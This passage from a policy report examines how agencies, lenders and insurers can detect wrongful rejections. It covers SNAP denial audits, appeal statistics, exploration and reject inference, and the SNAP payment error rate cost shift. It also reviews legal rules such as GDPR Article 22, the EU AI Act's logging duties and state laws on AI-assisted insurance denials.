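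Procedural denials are common. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* examined one state's records from 2011 to 2022. Procedural reasons accounted for 56% of denials among new applicants and 81% of denials at renewal. Of the participants with no earnings in the year before renewal, 39% lost their benefits, mostly for procedural reasons. Some of them may have had other income or no longer wanted the benefit, so the records don't show how many were eligible. The audit doesn't show this either, because a reviewer who confirms that a form never arrived doesn't need to check income.

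For households that receive benefits, reviewers normally carry out a field investigation, including an interview, to work out what the household should have received. They audit denials mainly through a desk review. The largest states also have to check at least 1,020 accepted cases a year but only 680 denials. If reviewers interviewed even a fraction of the denied households to find out whether they had qualified, the audit could estimate silent exclusions directly.

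State rates ranged from 6.2% in South Dakota to 75.2% in Georgia in 2025, and they can change quickly. Utah's rate fell from 67.2% to 30.0% in a year and New Mexico's from 53.6% to 17.0%, while Ohio's rose from 33.3% to 50.2%. Even with the smallest permitted samples, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 11 points. A corrected letter template could explain a large fall, since one faulty template puts an error into every case that uses it. But the published state totals don't separate faulty letters from wrong decisions, so they can't show whether fewer eligible households went without food aid.

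When reviewers find an incorrect denial, they report it to the state, which can restore the lost benefits. A household outside the sample gains only if the state also looks for others with the same problem.

### Why appeals are a poor sample

Appeals are a poor substitute for a sample of rejected cases because people decide for themselves whether to appeal, even though the operator can collect appeals for free.

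In KFF's 2024 figures for Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials and won 80.7% of those appeals. These figures are consistent with very different error rates. If every appeal reached the right result, each row of this table fits both figures exactly.

| True share of denials that were wrong | Wrongly denied patients who appealed | Correctly denied patients who appealed |
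|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 31% | 3.2% |
| 60% | 15% | 5.5% |
| 80.7% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

The first and last rows are equally hard to believe. In the last row, patients are equally likely to appeal whether or not the denial was wrong, but doctors often know which denials they can overturn. In the first row, nearly every wrongly denied patient appeals, but many people don't know they have the right. The truth probably lies between the two, but the appeal figures can't narrow it down further.

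Overturn rates don't show which insurers make better decisions. Insurers on HealthCare.gov reversed a much smaller share of the denials they reconsidered than Medicare Advantage insurers did, but HealthCare.gov patients also appealed far less often. The rates are also hard to compare because the Medicare Advantage figures cover requests for approval before treatment, when a doctor is waiting for an answer, while the HealthCare.gov figures cover claims for payment.

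Changes in overturn rates are also hard to interpret. The share of appealed denials that were overturned in Medicare Advantage fell in 2025. Insurers may have made fewer mistakes, patients may have appealed weaker cases, or the people who decide appeals may have become stricter. Regulators could tell these explanations apart if independent doctors reviewed a random sample of 300 denials each year.

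Appeals are still useful as leads. If an applicant wins because a tax record was 18 months old, the agency can search for everyone else it rejected based on records from the same source. The agency can also use a sample of rejected cases to estimate how many errors appeals catch. If one of the 23 wrongly rejected people in the sample had appealed, it could estimate that about 4% of such people appeal, though 23 cases are too few for a precise figure.

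### Letting some borderline cases through

When rejection prevents the outcome from happening, the operator can accept a few of the cases it would normally reject and observe their outcomes, which researchers call exploration. Suppose 9,000 applicants score just below a lender's cut-off. The lender approves a random 2% of them, or 180 people, and 135 repay. It can then estimate that about 75% of the whole group would have repaid, with a 95% range of roughly 69% to 81%.

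That would mean about 6,750 people were wrongly rejected, since they would have repaid. The lender shouldn't necessarily approve everyone in the group, because the losses on the other 25% might exceed the profit on the good loans. But it now knows roughly how many good borrowers its cut-off excludes, and it has examples for training its next model.

Chien and colleagues warn that random approval can hurt the people it selects. A borrower who can't repay gets a default on her record, and a patient picked for random screening may go through needless tests. They also consider recourse, or telling a rejected person what she could change to be accepted. This works best when the change makes her a better borrower, such as paying off a debt. If the change affects only her score, people may game the system. When the operator doesn't know which kind of change it is asking for, Chien and colleagues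 suggest combining recourse with random approval.

Exploration is safer at an early gate, because passing a case to the next stage commits the operator to very little. If a buyer sends a random 5% of screened-out bids to its evaluators, it uses only their reading time. A benefits agency has less reason to explore, because it can investigate a rejected applicant's income without first paying her benefits.

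The best evidence that exploration can be worthwhile comes from hiring. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) used a large American company's records of applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science to compare recruiters' choices of whom to interview with those of two models. The standard model selected the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty, so if two applicants had the same estimated chance, it ranked the one with the less certain estimate higher.

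| Who chose the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

The standard model was best at finding people the company would hire, but it selected less than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews as the recruiters did. The exploring model was five percentage points less successful at finding people the company would hire, but it selected nearly six times as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the standard model. Black and Hispanic applicants still gained when the models were not given applicants' race, ethnicity or gender.

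No company used either model, so these are estimates. The researchers knew the results only for interviews that took place and inferred the rest from similar applicants. They also measured success mainly by whether the company hired the applicant, and hiring decisions can be biased too.

A model that explores by selecting the applicants with the most uncertain predictions doesn't replace a random sample, because their results can't be projected onto everyone it rejects. It also gives no exploration bonus to an applicant it rejects with high confidence because of a false record.

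### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Some organisations already have the data for a natural experiment. Suppose a lender assigns applications at random to two loan officers, 1,000 to each.

| | Lenient officer | Strict officer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 500 | 200 |
| Repaid | 630 | 475 | 155 |

Because each officer saw a random set of applications, the two groups of applicants should be alike. The lenient officer approved 200 more people than the strict one, and 155 more repaid. So about 78% of the applicants whom only the strict officer would reject are good borrowers, and the lender learned this without approving anyone at random.

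This calculation assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. If the officers use different criteria, the gap between their results mixes several kinds of applicant. The calculation also provides no information about the 300 people even the lenient officer rejected.

Li and colleagues could make this comparison because the company assigned applicants randomly to screeners. Applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the strict screeners' extra rejections did not improve the quality of the applicants they chose.

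A single automated gate applies the same rule to everyone, so it has no lenient and strict officers to compare. Its operator could create a similar comparison by randomly assigning each applicant to one of two thresholds, which is a form of exploration.

### Bounds and imputation

An operator that can neither investigate nor experiment can still calculate how high the error rate among rejected cases could be. The next table shows this limit for the 39,000 rejections, with the reject sample for comparison.

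| What the agency knows or assumes | Eligible people rejected | Wrongful-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about rejected people | 0 to 39,000 | 0% to 41% |
| They are no more likely to be eligible than people just above the cut-off, half of whom are | 0 to 19,500 | 0% to 25% |
| 23 of 300 sampled rejections were wrong | 1,900 to 4,400 | 3.2% to 7.2% |

The ranges in the first two rows reflect the real uncertainty but are too wide to guide most decisions. Checking 300 files narrows them more than the assumption does.

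Lenders often fill in the missing answers instead, a practice they call reject inference. A model learns from accepted applicants who repaid and then predicts, or imputes, what the rejected ones would have done. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, set out the two assumptions that this requires:

- Accepted and rejected people with the same records have the same chance of repaying.
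- Every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance.

The first assumption fails if a loan officer noticed something in a meeting and didn't record it in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes a similar point about judges, who may have information that isn't in the recorded data. In that case, the paper derives only a range for some measures of error. It gives a single estimate only under assumptions like these two.

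A fixed cut-off violates the second assumption because nobody below it has any chance of acceptance. Imputation must then rely on the assumption that patterns seen above the cut-off also hold below it. For an eligible seasonal worker with unusual records, this can repeat the mistake the agency is trying to find.

Coston and colleagues tested imputation on 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers simulated new funding decisions and defaults based on the real ones, so that they would know the outcome for every applicant. Models looked fairer when judged on funded applicants alone than on all applicants, and some also looked more accurate. Imputation generally produced better models than ignoring the rejected applicants. But the simulated decisions depended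 only on recorded information, which guaranteed that the first assumption was true. The test shows what imputation can do when that assumption holds, but a real lender can't be sure that it does.

Imputation can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose an agency rejects 50% of one group and 20% of another, and its imputation model underestimates the eligible share of rejected people by 10 percentage points in both. The agency will underestimate the eligible share of the whole first group by five points (50% × 10) and of the whole second group by two, so its comparison will be off by three points even though the model is equally wrong about rejected people in both groups. Valdrighi and colleagues derive this rule and warn that a system trained to shrink the measured gap could do so through this distortion, leaving the real gap unchanged.

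In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. They suggest filling in missing labels where experts consistently make the same decision. This is reasonable if the experts agree because the case is clear. But caseworkers at a benefits gate may agree because they all read the same false employment record, and the method would then use their shared mistake as a label.

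### Testing with invented applicants

Outsiders can test a gate without access to its records by sending it applications they wrote themselves. Researchers have long studied hiring this way, using pairs of fictitious résumés that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. Li and colleagues cite a large 2022 experiment of this type, in which Kline and colleagues found evidence of discrimination against Black applicants across a range of companies.

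Test applications can reveal errors that don't show up in real data, because the tester knows the right answer in advance. An agency could write 200 valid applications for fictional people with several small employers and count how many its gate rejects. If the gate rejects 60, it has wrongly rejected 30% of them, whatever its accuracy on past cases.

But the tester decided how many unusual cases to include, so 60 out of 200 does not estimate the wrongful-rejection rate. The test also has to resemble real use. A plain email to a bid mailbox does not test a filter that blocks attachments, and an invented benefit claimant has no tax or bank records for the gate to misread. Sending false claims to a live benefits system could also be illegal, so outsiders would need the agency's permission or a test copy of the system.

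### What the operator has to store

Most of these methods depend on records that the operator makes at the moment of rejection. The minimum is short:

| Item | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The inputs, including any documents | An investigator can check the facts and rerun the decision |
| The source and date of each outside record | The agency can spot stale data and find everyone affected by a bad source |
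| The version of the model and rules | The agency can trace a fault to one version and reopen the cases it decided |
| The score | The agency can sample more cases near the threshold |
| The threshold in force that day | The agency can tell a change of policy from a change in applicants |
| The specific reason | Reviewers can test it, and analysts can group similar rejections |
| The notice, with its date and address | Reviewers can see whether the person had a fair chance to respond |

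If the operator samples some cases more heavily or accepts some at random, it must also store each case's chance of selection to reweight the results.

The name a supplier gives its model may not identify the version, as the unannounced change in Claude Opus 4.6 showed. An operator that rents a model can run the same test cases every day and store the answers, which would at least show when such a change happened.

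Storing case records is cheap for most gates. At 100 kilobytes per case, the 39,000 rejections would take up about four gigabytes. The operator should keep the records at least until the appeal deadline has passed and investigators have finished the reject sample, even if the law allows earlier deletion.

Privacy is a stronger objection, because the files contain bank statements and medical details of people who got nothing from the agency. The agency can let only investigators and auditors see the files and delete the documents after a fixed period. A platform that removes millions of posts could keep full copies of a random few thousand and only the score, version and reason for the rest. It has to choose them when it removes the posts, because it can't sample posts it has already deleted.

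## Laws and incentives that make rejections visible or hide them

An agency is more likely to store and re-examine its rejected cases if a law requires it or if wrongful rejections cost it money. A 2025 law will charge U.S. states for errors in the food aid benefits they pay out, but states face no comparable charge for wrongly denying a household.

### How the payment error rate works

Every month, states re-examine a random sample of the households that receive SNAP benefits. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which funds the benefits, then rechecks some of those cases. FRAC (2026) explains that the resulting payment error rate has three components:

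- benefits that went to ineligible households
- overpayments to eligible households
- underpayments to eligible households

USDA adds up payments to ineligible households, overpayments to eligible ones and underpayments, then divides by total benefits, so underpayments do not cancel out overpayments. For example, a state might pay out $10 million in a month, including $200,000 to ineligible households and $300,000 in overpayments to eligible ones, and underpay others by $100,000. Its error rate would be 6%, whereas subtracting the underpayments would give 4%. Errors of $58 or less in an eligible household's monthly benefit do not count.

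USDA (2026) put the national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, split this into 9.28% overpayments, including those to ineligible households, and 1.33% underpayments. Most overpayment cases involved households that qualified for some benefit but received the wrong amount.

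A wrongly denied household receives nothing, so it cannot appear in a sample of recipients. The separate audit of denials covers such households, but the consequences for states are much weaker. USDA can require a corrective plan from a state that does badly, and it used to pay bonuses to states that did well. According to FRAC, the 2018 farm bill ended those bonuses.

The 2025 law ties much more money to the payment error rate. Until now, the federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. From fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027, each state's share of that cost will depend on its error rate.

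| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

For the first year, a state can use its rate from either fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2026. States with a rate of at least 13.33% get a delay of up to two years. Under this rule, Georgia, at 15.21%, would owe nothing in fiscal 2028, while New Jersey, which cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year, could owe about $100 million.

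Congress may postpone the whole scheme, which is otherwise due to start in October 2027. On 6 December 2026, its agriculture committee leaders released a farm bill that would move the start to fiscal 2030. MPR News' *U.S. farm bill text released, calls for food-aid program renewal* (2026) describes the text as an opening bid, although the bill's supporters want a vote before the end of the year. The House Freedom Caucus, a conservative group, objected the next day, according to Times Republican's *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance* (2026). Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, had already argued against a delay because it would let high-error states keep charging federal taxpayers for improper benefits.

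### Whether the penalty rewards exclusion

Bergh and Rosenbaum, of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, argue that a state that pays an eligible family risks getting the amount wrong and raising its payment error rate, while a state that denies or delays the family's benefits runs no such risk. FRAC calls this "a textbook case of bad incentives" and gives the extreme example of a state that denies every application and so makes no payment errors.

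Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, replies that the error rate does not reward exclusion in general. Corinth, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, shows that enrolling one more household lowers a state's rate whenever

expected error / benefit < the state's current payment error rate.

Suppose a state pays $100 million a month in benefits, with $10.62 million in errors. If it turns away eligible households that it would have correctly paid $1 million, its error rate rises from 10.62% to 10.73%, because the errors stay the same while the total shrinks. Denying people whose benefits are easy to calculate is therefore a bad way to reduce the rate. Corinth adds that enrolling very poor households with clear eligibility and large benefits is a good way to reduce it.

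The same condition works against people whose circumstances are hard to verify, as Corinth acknowledges. If a household is ineligible, its whole benefit counts as an error. Leaving aside mistakes in the amount, enrolling a household lowers a state's 10.62% error rate only if the household has more than about an 89% chance of being eligible. A state trying to get below 6% has reason to be stricter. A household with a 92% chance would slightly lower the current rate, but its expected error rate of 8% is above the state's target.

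With the costs used earlier, a benefits gate should reject people automatically only when their chance of being eligible is below 2%. States cannot lawfully deny someone who has an 85% chance of being eligible, but they can ask her for more documents. If she is eligible but can't produce them, she loses the benefit for a procedural reason, and the audit of denials may count that decision as correct.

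States will also have a simpler reason to keep their caseloads down once they pay part of the benefits. At a 15% share, a household that receives $300 a month costs the state $540 a year, even if the state calculates the benefit correctly. Corinth accepts this point too, but notes that the federal government would still pay at least 85%.

Accuracy can be worth far more to a state than a smaller caseload. Corinth estimates that California could save $3.8 billion over two years by getting its fiscal 2026 error rate below 6%. But the reward for accuracy is uncertain because the rate comes from a small sample. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) calculate in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* that a typical state's 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 percentage points wide, while the middle bands in the table are only two points wide. A state could become more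 accurate and still move into a more expensive band by chance. By contrast, it would save money on every household it dropped, as long as it stayed in the same band.

For households already receiving benefits, the formula encourages states to overpay rather than underpay. If the correct benefit is $300, overpaying by $100 produces an error rate of 25% ($100 of $400), while underpaying by $100 produces a rate of 50% ($100 of $200). An overpayment of up to $58 slightly lowers the state's rate, because it adds to total benefits without counting as an error. Corinth suggests dividing instead by the benefits households should have received, which would remove the bias towards overpaying but still not count wrongful denials.

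### What the fall in caseloads shows

The number of households receiving SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, although unemployment rose slightly. By December, 5.7 million people had lost benefits, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Many of them lost benefits because of a law that extended work requirements and removed some refugees and asylum seekers from the programme. The Center's *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) argues that losses so far above the official forecast suggest that people the law did not target are also losing aid. This is plausible, but the forecast could also have been too low.

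Arizona provides the most direct evidence for the critics. Shortly after laying off hundreds of eligibility workers, the state began demanding more documents to bring its error rate below 6%. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that it apparently denied applicants who could not prove who lived in their household, even when nobody had reason to doubt them. Some people with the right documents could not get through by phone for the required interview. Arizona's caseload halved in ten months, and the state has since reversed the household rule. This shows how a drive for accuracy can exclude eligible people, but not how many of those who lost benefits were eligible.

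Corinth tested whether caseloads fell furthest where states had most to gain from a lower error rate. The law's temporary rules gave states different incentives to reduce their fiscal 2026 rates. A state in the middle group below could reduce its bills for fiscal 2028 and 2029 by lowering its rate, while a state in the top group could avoid paying in those years by keeping its rate high.

| Payment error rate, fiscal 2024 | Incentive to cut the fiscal 2026 rate | States, including Washington, D.C. | Average change in caseload |
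|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Weak | 8 | −7.0% |
| 6% to 13.33% | Strong | 33 | −10.3% |
| Above 13.33% | None | 10 | −7.2% |

Without Arizona, the average fall in the middle group was 9.0%. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and they disappeared when Corinth gave more weight to states with larger caseloads.

The test is evidence against the idea that states cut their caseloads in proportion to the savings on offer. But as Corinth says, it can't detect a response that all states shared. Such a response is quite likely, because every state will face the permanent rules by fiscal 2030 and few officials would plan their staffing around a two-year exemption. Georgia is in the group with no incentive, yet it began requiring most households to prove their eligibility twice as often.

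Neither side has measured wrongful rejections. Corinth counts households, so his figures would be the same whether or not the people who left food aid were eligible. The critics have shown that wrongful denials carry no comparable penalty and that some states made it harder to qualify. Someone would have to investigate a random sample of the people who left to find out how many were eligible.

Congress could also count wrongly denied benefits as errors. Under a combined error rate, a state would usually do better to enroll every household with at least a 50% chance of being eligible, rather than only those with at least an 89% chance. Reviewers would first have to establish what each sampled household should have received, which the audit of denials does not normally do.

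### Notice and reasons

Financial penalties influence how an agency sets up its gate, and a duty to give notice helps the people it rejects. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must notify welfare recipients of its reasons and give them a hearing before it stops their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It weighed the recipient's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards against the burden on the government. A sample of rejected cases would help judges assess the risk of error, but few agencies draw one.

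These rulings protect people who already receive a benefit. The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional protection, although many lower courts have said they do. Federal regulations protect applicants in some programmes. When a state denies a household SNAP, it must send a written notice giving the reason, and the household has 90 days to ask for a hearing.

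A rejection notice that gives only a vague reason is not enough. Michigan's letters to food-aid recipients who matched the police list of felony warrants mentioned a criminal justice disqualification and told people to contact the police. The appeals court that ruled for Walter Barry in 2016 also found these letters inadequate. Someone in Barry's position would have needed to know which warrant the state had found to show that it was somebody else's.

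In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such decisions if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

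An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling could also affect benefits agencies that rely heavily on another organisation's automated assessment. It is less clear how much checking an employee has to do before a decision stops being solely automated.

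In February 2025 the court ruled on what people can learn about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used the personal data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that an organisation could explain how different data would have changed the result. If an agency told someone with a false employment record that she would have qualified without that job on her file, she would know which record to correct.

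Notice and reasons let people find out why the gate rejected them, but not if they never learn of the decision, for example because the letter went to an old address. Article 22 protects individuals, so it would not have helped a company like Blue Glacier. No duty like the Digital Services Act's requirement to notify authors covers web pages left out of training data. Even a clear letter achieves little if the appeal reruns the same check, so the South African judgment against the ban on new evidence matters.

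### Records that survive the decision

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Suppliers must build these systems to record events automatically. Under *Article 26*, agencies using these systems must keep the logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, agencies must also tell people when they use such a system to make or assist a decision about them, and public authorities must check that the system is in an EU database.

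None of these duties applies to benefit systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act to postpone them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 and attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

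Older systems may have more time to comply. The amendments also clarify a grace period for systems already on the market, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring such systems into compliance.

Keeping logs for six months is a useful minimum. If the bank regulator's filter log had lasted that long, it would still have existed when Blue Glacier phoned about its missing bid. But email filters and procurement are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Six months may also be too short for a rejected applicant who learns of the mistake a year later, or for investigators who want to compare one year's rejections with the next.

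The Act also leaves much of the content of the logs open. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it lists details that the log must contain, including the input data that led to a match. For benefit systems, it requires logging only of events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system. An agency could keep a log for six months and still be unable to reconstruct a rejection if, for example, it did not save the tax record that the model used.

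Some gates fall outside the Act because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. South Africa's bank check and the wage test in American unemployment insurance would probably not count as AI if a European agency used them. A logging duty that covers only AI therefore leaves out some of the gates with the best evidence of silent exclusion.

Logs make it possible to check a rejection later, but someone has to review them. The AI Act requires agencies to monitor high-risk systems but not to investigate a random sample of rejected cases, so an agency could keep perfect logs for years without learning how often it wrongly rejects people.

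### Denials that require a doctor

Several American states practice a form of one-sided automation by requiring a person to make certain health insurance denials. California's law, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use software to review requests for care, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care as not medically necessary. Texas goes further by barring automated systems from making such a denial even in part, and it lets the state's insurance commissioner audit their use. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each of these denials using independent medical judgment.

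These laws require a person to review the case, which removes one condition of silent exclusion, but they do not guarantee a careful review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of the process. A regulator cannot tell from a signature whether a doctor read the file or approved a batch of denials, so it would have to check how long the reviews took and how often doctors disagreed with the software.

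The laws also cover only some denials. California's rule concerns medical necessity, so software can still reject a claim because a form is missing or a policy has lapsed. Federal law generally prevents states from applying such rules to employers that pay their workers' medical costs directly, and those employers' plans cover most Americans who get insurance through an employer. Medicare Advantage plans instead follow federal rules, which also require a health professional to review denials based on medical necessity.

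If the reviewing doctor makes a mistake, the review does not help a patient who doesn't appeal. California requires insurers to review their tools periodically for accuracy, but not to have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of denials. Re-examining a sample would also show whether the human reviews make any difference.

### Federal rules on high-impact AI

US federal agencies follow an April 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies work. It classifies an AI use as high-impact if the output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these safeguards in place for such uses:

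- testing before deployment
- an assessment of the likely impact
- continued monitoring
- staff training
- human oversight
- a way for affected people to seek review or appeal
- feedback from users and the public

An agency that can't comply with the memo's rules must stop using the system or get a waiver from its own chief AI officer. The rules could expose wrongful rejections if testing included eligible people with unusual records, but the memo does not specify such tests or require agencies to sample rejected cases.

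The safeguards also depend on how each agency classifies its own systems. In the 2024 federal inventory, agencies listed more than 1,700 AI uses and classed 227 as affecting rights or safety, the categories that "high-impact" later replaced. Many of the uses were routine office tools, so the low share is less of a concern than how agencies class borderline cases. If software summarises a bid and an official makes the decision, the agency can argue that the summary was not a principal basis for the decision, even if the official never opened the bid. A lawyer complained to Washington Technology that few civilian agencies report AI bid evaluation as high-impact, and this argument could help explain why.

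Outsiders have little chance of challenging a classification they cannot see. The Defense Department does not have to list its individual AI uses in the public inventory, so the inventory would not settle TRAX's dispute with the Army. A civilian agency is unlikely to classify a mail filter as high-impact, even though such a filter apparently stopped Blue Glacier's bid.

The 2025 memo replaced a 2024 version that required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The new memo's list of required safeguards omits that duty. An applicant may therefore have a right to appeal without learning that AI was involved, unless another law requires the agency to tell her.

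States run SNAP, Medicaid and unemployment insurance, so the memo does not directly cover most of the systems that decide who gets those benefits. The older federal audits of denials in SNAP and unemployment insurance apply whether a person or a computer made the decision.
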